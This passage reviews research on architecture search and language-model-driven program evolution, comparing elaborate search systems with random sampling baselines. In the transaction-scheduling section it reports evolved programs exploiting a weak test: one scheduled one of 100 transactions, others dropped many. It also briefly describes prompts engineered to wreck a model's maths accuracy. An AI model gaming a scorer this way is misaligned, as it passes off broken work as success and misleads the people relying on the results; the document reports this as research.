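The CIFAR-10 errors are averages over repeated training runs, except for ENAS, where only the best result is available. Li and Talwalkar also report 2.85% for early stopping on CIFAR-10, but that is the best of ten runs. The DARTS rows are for its stronger variant.

Random search with weight sharing had the best perplexity on Penn Treebank of any search method in the comparison and came close to DARTS on images. A hand-designed network did better on Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 54.4, helped by a more elaborate output layer that the searched cells lacked.

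The weight-sharing result somewhat overstates how well random search did, because Li and Talwalkar adjusted its settings until it matched or beat DARTS and didn't tune DARTS in the same way. On CIFAR-10, random search with DARTS's original settings had an average error of 3.45% across four trials, against 2.94% for their rerun of DARTS. Longer training, a larger network and more candidates reduced the average to 3.03%. Random search with early stopping is a fairer comparison because it ran on default settings. It lost to DARTS on both tasks, but by much less than the older baselines had suggested, so it is more accurate to say that random search nearly matched DARTS.

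The differences are also small compared with chance variation. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their Penn Treebank search with new random seeds, perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, a change five times as large as their lead over the published DARTS result. Six runs on CIFAR-10 had error rates from 2.85% to 3.00%. In their rerun of DARTS, the design that ranked first of four after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600.

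Most teams had reported a single run, and other researchers often couldn't reproduce the result. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers on new search methods published at the main machine learning conferences since 2018, and none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Some came without code, and the rest left out the random seeds. Even with the ENAS team's own final design and code, Li and Talwalkar couldn't get the published perplexity of 56.3.

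### Search methods with bad feedback

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used a weaker baseline than Li and Talwalkar did, with random designs chosen without any search. They ran each search method ten times, drew one random design for each run, and trained all the designs the same way.

On Penn Treebank, the random designs averaged a validation perplexity of 60.13, compared with 59.88 for ENAS, 60.61 for DARTS, and 61.99 for NAO, a method that learns to predict how well a design will score. On CIFAR-10, the random designs averaged 96.44% accuracy, and the three methods averaged between 96.62% and 96.86%. Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods significantly beats random sampling. This is a little too strong, because their own tests show significant gains for ENAS and NAO on CIFAR-10, though of less than half a percentage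 point.

To find the cause, they shrank the language cell to two nodes, which leaves only 2! × 4² = 32 designs, and trained each one ten times to get the true ranking. They compared this with the ranking from the shared weights using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau was almost exactly zero. For image cells, they used NAS-Bench-101, a public dataset with the measured accuracy of 423,624 designs, and the average tau was about 0.2. The search methods had therefore been learning from scores that were poor predictors of which designs were good.

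Yu and colleagues then reran ENAS and NAO on NAS-Bench-101, replacing the shared-weight scores with measured accuracies. ENAS's chance of beating random search on the same budget rose from 7% to 90%, and NAO's from 62% to 92%. The search space and methods were the same, so the difference came from the feedback. ENAS could learn a lot from its trials when their scores were informative.

Other teams also had trouble with weight sharing. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that shared-weight rankings were far from the true ones. In *To Share or Not To Share* (2020), weight sharing helped random search only inconsistently, and in one setting a run with it had a 61% chance of beating a run without it. In *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021), Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann blame several of the common tricks for training the shared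 weights, and find that with proper training, simple random search competes with the complex methods. Better feedback therefore helps random search as well as methods that propose designs more cleverly. If a test is reliable and takes little compute, a program can draw thousands of designs at random and select the best.

### A space full of good designs

Bad feedback is only part of the explanation. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight search methods on five image datasets with the average random design from each method's own search space. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the method did worse than the average random design. Only PDARTS, a refinement of DARTS, did better on all five datasets.

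They also trained 214 random designs from the DARTS image space on CIFAR-10. Accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. A search that always found the best of the 214 would have beaten an average random draw by only 0.53 percentage points, while retraining the same design with a different seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average. Comparisons in this space can therefore show little about how well a search method chooses designs.

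Most of the networks' accuracy came from choices people made before the search began. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual set of operations with a deliberately poor one, the accuracy of random designs dropped by only 0.18 points. The number of cells, which people set by hand, mattered more than which design the search picked. Going from the simplest training procedure to the most elaborate changed accuracy by over 3 points, while the largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69. With the best training procedure, the best of eight random designs reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point short of the best published result.

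A tie with random search is therefore evidence that a method is blind only if an informed method could have clearly beaten random search, which wasn't possible in the DARTS space. By Campbell's later definition, a random draw from that space is barely blind, since anyone familiar with image networks had good reason to expect the resulting network to work. The people who designed the space had already built a great deal of knowledge into it.

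It is mostly true that the automated part of these systems contributed almost nothing, as someone who thinks the outer loop is blind could point out. People made the progress by improving the search spaces and training procedures. But the experiments randomised only the choices that hardly mattered, so they can't show whether progress in the outer loop needs knowledge.

If a good search method shows little advantage in a space where most designs are good, it should show more in a wider space. Bender, Liu and colleagues tested this at Google in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020), using ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. They searched with reinforcement learning and carefully trained shared weights. One search took about as much computation as fully testing 15 to 30 random designs, and they restricted the random designs to those that ran at about the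 required speed.

| Possible designs (at most) | Searched design | Best of 20 random designs | Best of 250 random designs | Earlier reference design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10²¹ | 76.3% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| about 10²⁸ | 76.4% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.2% |
| about 10⁴³ | 76.6% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 76.5% |

The searched designs' lead over 20 random designs grows from 0.9 points to 2.0 and then 2.5 as the search space gets larger. Nearly all of this increase comes from random search getting worse as more bad options are added, while the searched designs stay at about the same level. The largest space also has a stricter speed limit and some different components, so size isn't the only thing that changes. The last column is weaker evidence for automation, because the reference designs, which came from earlier work by people and by search programs, are within 0.2 points of the new ones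 every time.

Informed search also won in *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019), where a trained controller's designs for labelling the parts of an image reliably scored higher than random ones, with 20 designs on each side. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, treats it as established that random search is less efficient than the alternatives. So random search does not always match informed search, though it did about as well in a few small, popular search spaces where most designs were good.

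### A space with almost nothing in it

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) went to the opposite extreme and removed as much human design from the search space as they could. Each candidate was a short program with three parts: Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer, and Learn changes the memory after each example. The available instructions were high-school-level mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, and did not include network layers or derivatives.

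The search method was plain evolution with blind mutations. Each cycle deleted the oldest candidate, picked a few of the rest at random, and added a mutated copy of the best of those. A mutation could add or remove an instruction, change one of its inputs, or scramble a whole part.

Real and colleagues measured how hard a task was by running a long random search and counting how many programs it had to test for each acceptable one. For linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line relationship to data, about 1 in 10 million random programs was acceptable, meaning that it beat a standard hand-written program. Evolution found acceptable programs five times as often. Its lead was much larger on tasks where good programs were rarer. On data with a nonlinear pattern, random search found no acceptable programs, but evolution did.

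Evolution's lead over random search should grow as the program gets longer. If a program has seven instructions, with ten options for each and only one of them correct, random search needs about 10 million tries to get all seven right at once. If each correct instruction improved the score by itself, evolution could fix them one at a time and would need about 180 mutations. An eighth instruction would multiply the number of random tries by ten but add only a few dozen mutations.

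Evolution's real advantage over random search on linear regression was fivefold, not 50,000-fold. It still needed about 2 million programs per success, or 200 runs of 10,000 programs each. Real and colleagues counted at most one success per run, which works against evolution, but this can explain little of the gap because so few runs succeeded. Accumulating partial progress is powerful only when that progress improves the score, and most half-right programs presumably scored no better than completely wrong ones.

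In the nonlinear experiment, Real and colleagues generated the data with small "teacher" networks. When they used a single teacher, evolution produced a program with that teacher's weights hard-coded. When they used 100 teachers with different weights, hard-coding no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation and gradient descent. Blind variation and selection had thus rediscovered gradient descent, although for this experiment the researchers allowed only the operations that a network like the teachers needs and fixed the length of each part of the program.

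A less restricted experiment started from empty programs, offered up to 58 operations for each of their two main parts, and used pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The best evolved program classified 84.06% of new images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network. The evolved program contained several known techniques, including a form of weight averaging. People still had to identify its adjustable constants before a further random search could tune them for full-sized images.

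This is the best case for blind variation in the history of architecture search and its offshoots, and it depended on tests that took very little compute. Each processor core could test between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second because the tasks were tiny. The CIFAR-10 experiment ran 10,000 processes for five days, and at those speeds it would have tested between 9 and 43 trillion programs. An agent that needs six hours of training per test would take about 7 billion years of machine time to run 10 trillion tests.

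Beating random search doesn't show that a proposer is informed, either, since AutoML-Zero's blind mutations also beat it by a huge margin. A fair test must give the proposer and the baseline the same number of trials, the same search space, the same feedback and the same chance to accumulate gains.

Architecture search did produce some useful designs, mainly compact image networks for phones. But most of today's large language models use variants of the transformer, which people designed in 2017. Researchers have since used language models to propose candidates, which lets the search draw on what people have written about earlier experiments. Simple random sampling has proved a surprisingly strong baseline here too.

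## Language-model program search tested against random sampling

Random designs did well in architecture search largely because people had filled the search space with good ones. Program search has a much wider space because a language model can write almost any program, and the system uses an automatic test to choose which ones to keep. The best-known systems combine the model with methods from evolutionary algorithms. Several teams have since asked whether those methods add anything beyond repeated calls to the same model.

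### One cycle of AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025. A user describes a problem in words and supplies a starting program, usually a naive one, and a test that scores programs. This preparation can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions.

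AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop that, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mimics natural selection, with the language model as the source of mutations. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives the steps:

1. The system draws earlier programs from a database and a prompt from a pool.
2. A language model writes a change to the code.
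3. The system compiles the new program and runs the test.
4. If the program is correct and ranks near the top, it goes into the database.

The database has rules to stop it filling up with near-copies of one successful program. It may keep several separate populations, called islands, or save the best program of each kind, such as the best short program and the best long one.

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so most comparisons use open systems with a similar design. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes one built at Sakana AI. Each cycle starts by picking an island at random and then a parent program from it. One rule for picking the parent ranks the programs by score and chooses the program ranked r with probability proportional to 1/r^α. With four programs and α = 1, the chances are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. Setting α to 0 makes all four equally likely, and a very large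 α means the best program is always the parent. Another rule favours programs that score above the median and have few offspring so far.

The prompt contains the parent's code, its scores and any written comments from the test. It also includes a few other programs for inspiration, some top scorers and others chosen at random. Every so often, a language model summarises what has worked recently, and later prompts include its recommendations.

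ShinkaEvolve can use several language models and favours those whose changes have recently brought the largest improvements. The chosen model edits part of the parent program, rewrites it or combines it with another program. If the result looks almost identical to an existing program, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. The system tests the programs that pass and stores the scores and comments for later prompts.

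Lange and colleagues tried this on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. They beat AlphaEvolve's packing after 150 programs, while earlier systems had typically needed thousands. They attribute this to how their system chooses parent programs, rejects near-duplicates and chooses models.

### Simpler ways to use the same model

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, point out that developers of these systems often don't compare them with anything simple. Risi works at Sakana AI, and Gideoni did part of the research there as an intern, so this is not a complaint from a rival. They propose two baselines. Beck and colleagues, whose experiments with random changes to a model's weights came up earlier, propose a third:

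- Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt every time, tests all the programs and keeps the best. No program influences any other.
- Sequential conditioned sampling asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. After ten such generations it starts again from nothing.
- Hill Sampling asks for 64 or 512 edits of the best program found so far. If the best of the edits scores at least as well, it becomes the program to edit in the next round.

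Independent sampling and sequential sampling select by score only when picking the final winner. Sequential sampling shows the model earlier programs and their scores, but a mediocre program is as likely to appear in the prompt as the best one. Hill Sampling also selects during the search, in about the simplest way possible. ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings of its own, while sequential sampling has three and independent sampling has none.

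### Nine mathematical problems at 20 dollars each

Gideoni and colleagues took nine problems from AlphaEvolve's original set and gave each method $20 worth of language-model calls per problem. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same short prompts, which gave very little advice on how to solve the problem.

| Problem | Better score | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
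|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
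| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and sequential sampling tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. "Competitive" is therefore a fair description of sequential sampling but generous for independent sampling. The AlphaEvolve column is only for reference, because AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

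The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. The record before AlphaEvolve was 592, so none of the three low-budget searches came close to what mathematicians already knew. Gideoni and colleagues say that language models often list the spheres' positions directly, at least at first, instead of extending a known arrangement, and using ShinkaEvolve did not prevent this.

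An important weakness of the comparison is that the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. Running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, so repeats would have been expensive. However, the researchers did adjust some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favor, because it wasn't competitive with its default settings. The baselines were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because their programs are independent and a computer can test many of them at once.

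Simple sampling did better still on ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems that are too hard to solve exactly, so programs are scored on how good their approximate answers are. With 50 programs per problem, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems. Gideoni and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that small edits waste trials when there are only 50, or that a strictly sequential search gets stuck with a poor early choice.

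Their third test is the most like AI research, because the programs train machine learning models. Gideoni and colleagues compared both baselines with AIDE, a search system designed for Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor for each of ten past competitions. First drafts almost never ran, because the competition descriptions left out small details of the data, so the baselines were allowed to debug each program until it worked. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE on six competitions, but independent sampling did so on only two. This was independent sampling's worst result, so its success at mathematics may not carry over to the outer loop.

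Gideoni and colleagues also searched for "scaffolds", programs that answer a question by making several calls to a language model. They used ShinkaEvolve, another system called ADAS and independent sampling to choose one scaffold each, based on 30 competition maths questions asked three times each. All three scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy on the next year's questions. A hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer lost about 5% and did best. When they tested the chosen scaffolds ten times, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the one from independent sampling 49% of the time. The searches had mostly selected scaffolds that scored well by luck, as expected from the earlier arithmetic on noisy scores, and changing how parents are chosen can't fix that.

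### Hints and formulations

The circle-packing prompt that comes with ShinkaEvolve gives the best known score, recommends circles of different sizes with larger ones towards the centre, and names a numerical optimiser that might help. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with the minimal prompt.

Six runs are too few to rule out chance. If the two prompts were equally good and four of the six runs were going to succeed, all three hinted runs would be among the successes one time in five. But the same hints, oddly, lowered the baselines' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that somebody watched ShinkaEvolve fail and wrote the hints to prevent its mistakes. If so, part of the system's apparent efficiency would come from the person who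 wrote the prompt.

The choice of formulation mattered even more. In the uncertainty inequality, the aim is to find a function that stops being negative as close to zero as possible, and whose Fourier transform (a description of the function as a mix of waves) does the same. Mathematicians had built such functions from four standard polynomials, and the search only had to choose how much of each to use. The mathematicians' best score was 0.3523, which AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved to 0.3521.

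Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem, allowing eight polynomials instead of four and rescaling them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. Searching within the old formulation had gained 0.0002, and changing the formulation gained another 0.0039, about twenty times as much.

Narrowing the search space had the opposite effect. With the radius of each circle capped at 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. The good unrestricted packings use circles with radii up to about 0.13, so the cap rules them out. In both cases, the choice of search method did not affect the result.

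This is like the finding in architecture search that people's decisions before the search mattered more than the search itself. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the main way to do better is to change the parts of the setup that these systems don't change. They show this clearly for the uncertainty inequality, but we can't tell from one successful reformulation how often a better one is available. A language model could also propose a new search space, though choosing among several would require a test that works across all of them.

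### Keeping the best program

Sequential sampling ignores scores while it searches, which seems wasteful. Beck and colleagues tested whether it helps to always build on the best program so far. They compared Hill Sampling, which does this, with their version of repeated sampling, in which the model edits the original program every time. Both methods got the same number of model outputs and three runs on each of three problems, and each problem used a different openly available model.

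Hill Sampling clearly did best on circle packing. In under five hours on eight GPUs, it also set a record among published methods, although it beat the previous record by less than a hundred-millionth. It did best on the Erdős problem too, but by a smaller margin, and repeated sampling had a high average. On sums and differences of sets it had no advantage, and every method's best run scored 1.1095.

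ShinkaEvolve had reached the same 1.1095 in the tests by Gideoni and colleagues, where independent sampling reached 1.1237. Beck and colleagues partly blame their starting program, which considered only whole numbers below 250. The best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. When Beck and colleagues removed the starting code, told a different model about these features and ran the search again, the score rose from 95.8% of AlphaEvolve's to 99.0%. Building on the best program can preserve its mistakes. Independent sampling avoids this because it writes every program from scratch.

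Beck and colleagues then tried extending Hill Sampling on the Erdős problem by keeping several top programs, adding random or deliberately dissimilar ones, running separate populations, and showing the model a history of its attempts. None of these changes helped significantly, and most made the results worse. So keeping the best program had some value, but they found none in the more elaborate kinds of selection.

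Training the model with evolution strategies raised the average score but not the best one, possibly because training made the outputs too alike. Beck and colleagues restored the variety by making the model's choices more random, but the best score still didn't improve. They also tried rewarding each altered model for its best score out of eight programs instead of its average score, but the results again fell short of Hill Sampling.

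### Rankings from a single run

All of these comparisons rest on a few runs, and Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolution or Illusion?* how misleading that can be. They ran each of three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run and the same language model throughout. This let them calculate what a researcher would have reported after fewer runs or iterations.

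On Cloudcast, a task about sending data to many places at low cost, EvoX had the lowest average score for a single run, at 1.19 against 1.33 for OpenEvolve and 1.50 for AdaEvolve. But EvoX scored highest on the best of 40 runs, at 1.82 against 1.52 for OpenEvolve and 1.59 for AdaEvolve. A system whose results vary widely can have a low average and still produce the best result over many runs, so the right choice depends on how many runs the user can do.

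The best way to divide a budget into runs also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on one scheduling task, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations. Long runs were often wasteful; on another task, AdaEvolve stopped improving after 40 iterations, and starting a new run would have been more useful than continuing.

In that other task, transaction scheduling, the aim was to order 100 database transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible. AdaEvolve's best program got the study's most impressive score, 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, by scheduling one transaction and leaving out the other 99. The test accepted this because it checked only that the schedule contained no repeats. OpenEvolve's best program, which scored 4,973, dropped about 45 transactions from one of the three workloads. EvoX's, which scored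 4,386, was the only winning program that scheduled every transaction.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction trick. If both scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, so AdaEvolve's first place among single runs on this task also came from the exploit. Oved and colleagues treat the discovery as a reason to run many seeds, since one or three runs would probably have missed the flaw. But more trials also make selection more likely to pick a program that exploits a flaw in the test, whatever method generates the proposals. Beck and colleagues had to tighten their test on the sets problem for the same reason.

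This makes Gideoni and colleagues' single runs of ShinkaEvolve look less reliable, but it is hard to say whether they overstate or understate its performance. Some results also favour the elaborate systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another such system, which outperformed ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with three others at matched cost, running it five times per task. Its best run came first in 15 of 16 comparisons.

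TurboEvolve asks the model for several different programs in one reply, instead of one program per call. As a control, Yang, Zhong and colleagues made separate calls with the same parents and inspiration. On their version of the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, the joint replies averaged 0.331 and the separate calls 0.347, with almost the same number of programs tested. So how one samples from a model affects the results. The model can avoid repeating its earlier suggestions within a joint reply, but not across independent calls.

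### A task where prompting alone stalled

Independent sampling loses most clearly in a study of mobile networks. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) used a language model to write controllers that divide a network's radio capacity among several services. In their main simulation, four services had guaranteed speeds, their signals faded at different times, and there was never enough capacity for all of them.

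Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. With prompting alone, the model wrote all 64 programs from the same prompt. With evolution from scratch, it wrote 16 programs from that prompt, then made 12 rounds of four edits, each to one of the four best programs so far. Other versions started from an existing program. The scores below are averages on 200 simulated signal traces not used in the search.

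| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.158 |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 |
| Evolution from a simple fixed rule | 0.529 |
| Expert's hand-written rule, no search | 0.613 |
| Evolution from the expert's rule | 0.677 |

Prompting alone gained little after the first few draws, while the evolutionary versions kept improving. This fits the earlier arithmetic on accumulating gains. Evolution's lead of 0.169 is about two standard errors, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. The lead also reflects more than selection, because the edit prompts included details of the parent's performance, and prompting alone had no such information.

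The starting program made at least as much difference. The simple fixed rule scored about −0.02 by itself, yet evolution from it did much better than evolution from scratch. It may have helped because it contained the formula relating signal quality to data rate, which the prompt left out. In another pair of runs, a 40-line program that started at 0.204 on the search traces reached 0.564 on average, while a 134-line program that started at 0.297 reached only 0.394. A program's score is evidently a poor guide to how much a search can improve it.

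These results don't really contradict those of Gideoni and colleagues. Independent sampling works if a single draw has a reasonable chance of being very good, which seems to be the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the nine mathematical problems. Haiku apparently couldn't write a good controller in one attempt. In a simpler, two-service version of the network problem, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari collected 144 single-attempt programs from two families of models. None beat a fixed division of the capacity that scored 0.930, while evolution found a controller that scored 0.940.

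### Random draws from a trained model

If random sampling does as well as evolution, that does not necessarily mean the proposals are random or the whole process is blind, because "random" means different things here. In architecture search, a random baseline picks from a list of designs without regard to how good they are, so any knowledge is in the list. A list of all possible 1,000-character strings, with 100 characters to choose from, would have 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries, and hardly any would run as programs.

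A language model writes a program piece by piece, and at each point it draws the next piece t from probabilities that it learned in training:

P(program | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Random sampling draws each program from the language model independently, without using the results of earlier trials, but the draws still depend on the problem. The model's probabilities come from an enormous amount of human code, textbooks and papers, so even the first draw may reflect a great deal of relevant knowledge. A program that suits the problem is therefore vastly more likely than a random string.

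Gideoni, Beck, Oved and their colleagues used a language model as the proposer in every method they compared. This kept the knowledge built into the proposer roughly constant, which is sensible for measuring what selection and feedback add, but the comparisons therefore can't measure that knowledge. If anything, a good score from independent sampling is evidence of knowledge, because the method uses no feedback and accumulates no gains. Its result can come only from the setup, the model and the number of draws. Random programs in *AutoML-Zero* almost never managed even linear regression, whereas independent sampling from a language model came within 0.1% of the pre-AlphaEvolve record for circle packing on a budget of 20 dollars.

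The winning programs also show signs of knowledge. A packing of 26 circles is a list of 78 numbers, and a blind search would have to vary them directly. The best programs of Lange and colleagues and of Beck and colleagues instead combine SLSQP, a standard optimiser that follows slopes, with simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually reduces their size or the tolerance for bad ones. The language model supplied these known methods, and the methods found the numbers. ShinkaEvolve's prompt had mentioned SLSQP, so its program is weaker evidence of the model's knowledge. But Hill Sampling reached the same top score on circle packing when Beck and colleagues removed the hints and the starting code.

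In TurboEvolve's 495 calls on circle packing, the first program in each reply was valid only 14.5% of the time and improved on its parent 9.1% of the time. About 63% of the valid programs were therefore improvements, compared with about 27% of blind mutations on the round bowl. The comparison isn't clean, because many parents were probably far from the best and the prompt contained other good programs to borrow from. But it suggests that the model had more difficulty writing a working program than choosing a change that would help.

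The network experiments show more precisely that the models' proposals were informed about what kind of rule to write but close to blind about its threshold. A good controller gives a service's capacity to the others when its signal becomes so weak that no amount of capacity will meet its target. When Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari stated the facts of this situation to the models confidently, 13 of 20 first programs included a rule for giving up the capacity, compared with 3 of 20 when the wording was hedged. Neither wording led to a first program that gave it up at the right signal level, so evolution had to find that level.

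Swapping one language model for another is a weaker test of the proposer than the comparison with random working edits described earlier, but it is easier to run. In the two-service network problem, 65% of the programs from a small Gemini model failed to load or run, compared with 5% of those from Claude. On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues improved their best score from 0.380898 to 0.380882 by changing the model, after all their additions to the selection method had failed to help. Neither result separates knowledge of the problem from skill at writing code. Both are consistent with the view that the proposer matters more than any refinement to selection beyond keeping the best program.

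Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari also describe an improvement that their search missed. They read five evolved controllers that scored below the expert's rule and found a numerical error in each. One controller overestimated the data rate of a good signal by a factor of five, so it gave services too little capacity. Changing one number in its code from 11.8 to 2.19 raised its score on the search traces from 0.32 to 0.73. Evolution averaged 0.68 on the same traces even when it started from the best program of an earlier search. This is the kind of repair that Turing expected from an intelligent experimenter. But the researchers had an advantage over the language model, because they knew the simulator's true maximum rate, which the prompt didn't mention.

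## Whether written feedback works like a gradient

Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari read the controllers' code and found numerical errors that a bare score wouldn't have revealed. A language model can also read more than a score. Unlike a score of zero, an error message about a missing column in the data points towards a particular repair, and another model's written criticism may too.

Some researchers think written feedback guides changes to prompts and programs the way the gradient guides changes to weights. If so, the outer loop has a direction to follow even though nobody can differentiate a program's text.

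### Passing criticism backwards

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, developed the idea furthest. Their system passes criticism back through a chain of language-model calls, much as backpropagation passes slopes back through a network. They describe the word "gradient" as a metaphor. In the simplest case, the system adjusts a prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every question:

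1. A model answers a question using the prompt.
2. A second call to a model evaluates the answer.
3. A model reads the answer and the evaluation and explains how to improve the answer.
4. A model reads the prompt, the answer and that explanation, and explains how to improve the prompt.
5. A model rewrites the prompt accordingly.

In one example, the original prompt told the model to think step by step and put a number on the last line. The revised prompt also told it to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and double-check the count. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

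The same procedure can revise a program directly. On hard LeetCode programming problems, GPT-4o solved 23% in one attempt and 36% with TextGrad. An earlier method, Reflexion, in which the model also reflects on its test errors, reached 31%. These figures don't separate the effect of criticism from the effect of extra attempts, because both methods let the model try again.

### Reflection plus selection

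*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) combines written feedback with an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a pool of prompts. In each cycle it picks one, runs the system on a few training questions, and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any text the test produced, such as compiler errors. A language model then reflects on what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same questions, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger validation set.

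One of the systems GEPA improved answers questions that require two searches. The original prompt for the second search only told the model to write a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version tells the model to look for what the first search missed. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. This advice presumably came from a run that failed in that way.

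Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights using one number per run. On six tasks with an 8-billion-weight model, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, and GRPO raised it to 48.9. GRPO scored higher on one of the tasks, competition mathematics, with 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO.

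The paper claims that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. This figure comes from an instruction-following task, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. But GRPO scored 35.9 on that task, slightly below the untrained model's 36.9, so the ratio compares GEPA with a training run that didn't improve the model. The results on the other tasks are better evidence.

GEPA spends most of its runs on validation, which only helps it choose between prompts. By the time it found its best prompt, 79 to 737 runs, depending on the task, had supplied written feedback. So the model learned a lot from a few examples, but GEPA needed many more validation runs to find out which of the model's edits were good.

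The rule for choosing which prompt to edit also had a large effect. GEPA keeps prompts that are the best on at least one validation question, discards those that another prompt makes redundant, and is more likely to edit those that lead on many questions. This rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points across four tasks. With the same kind of feedback, always editing the prompt with the best overall score gained only 6.1 points on average and made the system worse on the instruction-following task. TextGrad's usual rule is similar to this weaker one. In a separate comparison on GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad gained 6.1 points and GEPA 12.2, so much of GEPA's lead may come from selection.

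### What a gradient guarantees

In the earlier example with one weight, the loss at w = 1 was 16 and the slope was −16. If w rises by 0.016, the slope predicts that the loss will fall by 0.256, and it actually falls by 0.255. In general, for a smooth loss L with gradient g and a small learning rate α:

L(w − αg) ≈ L(w) − α|g|²

Unless the gradient is zero, a small enough step always lowers the loss, and the formula predicts by how much. Calculus also gives the slope for a whole chain, which is the product of the slopes of its parts. In that example, the model's output is y = 2w. At w = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to y is −8 and the slope of y with respect to w is 2, so the slope of the loss with respect to w is −16. If a weight affects the loss through several routes, the slopes for the routes add up, so opposing effects cancel in the right proportion.

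Written criticism has no such guarantee for small changes. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running GEPA with the score reversed, to find harmless-looking prompts that make a model worse. Adding a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, because the model ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. A critic would be unlikely to predict this from the text of the prompt.

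Criticism doesn't specify a step size either. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) adds that criticism doesn't specify which part of the prompt to change, and proposes having a model first mark the words that need editing.

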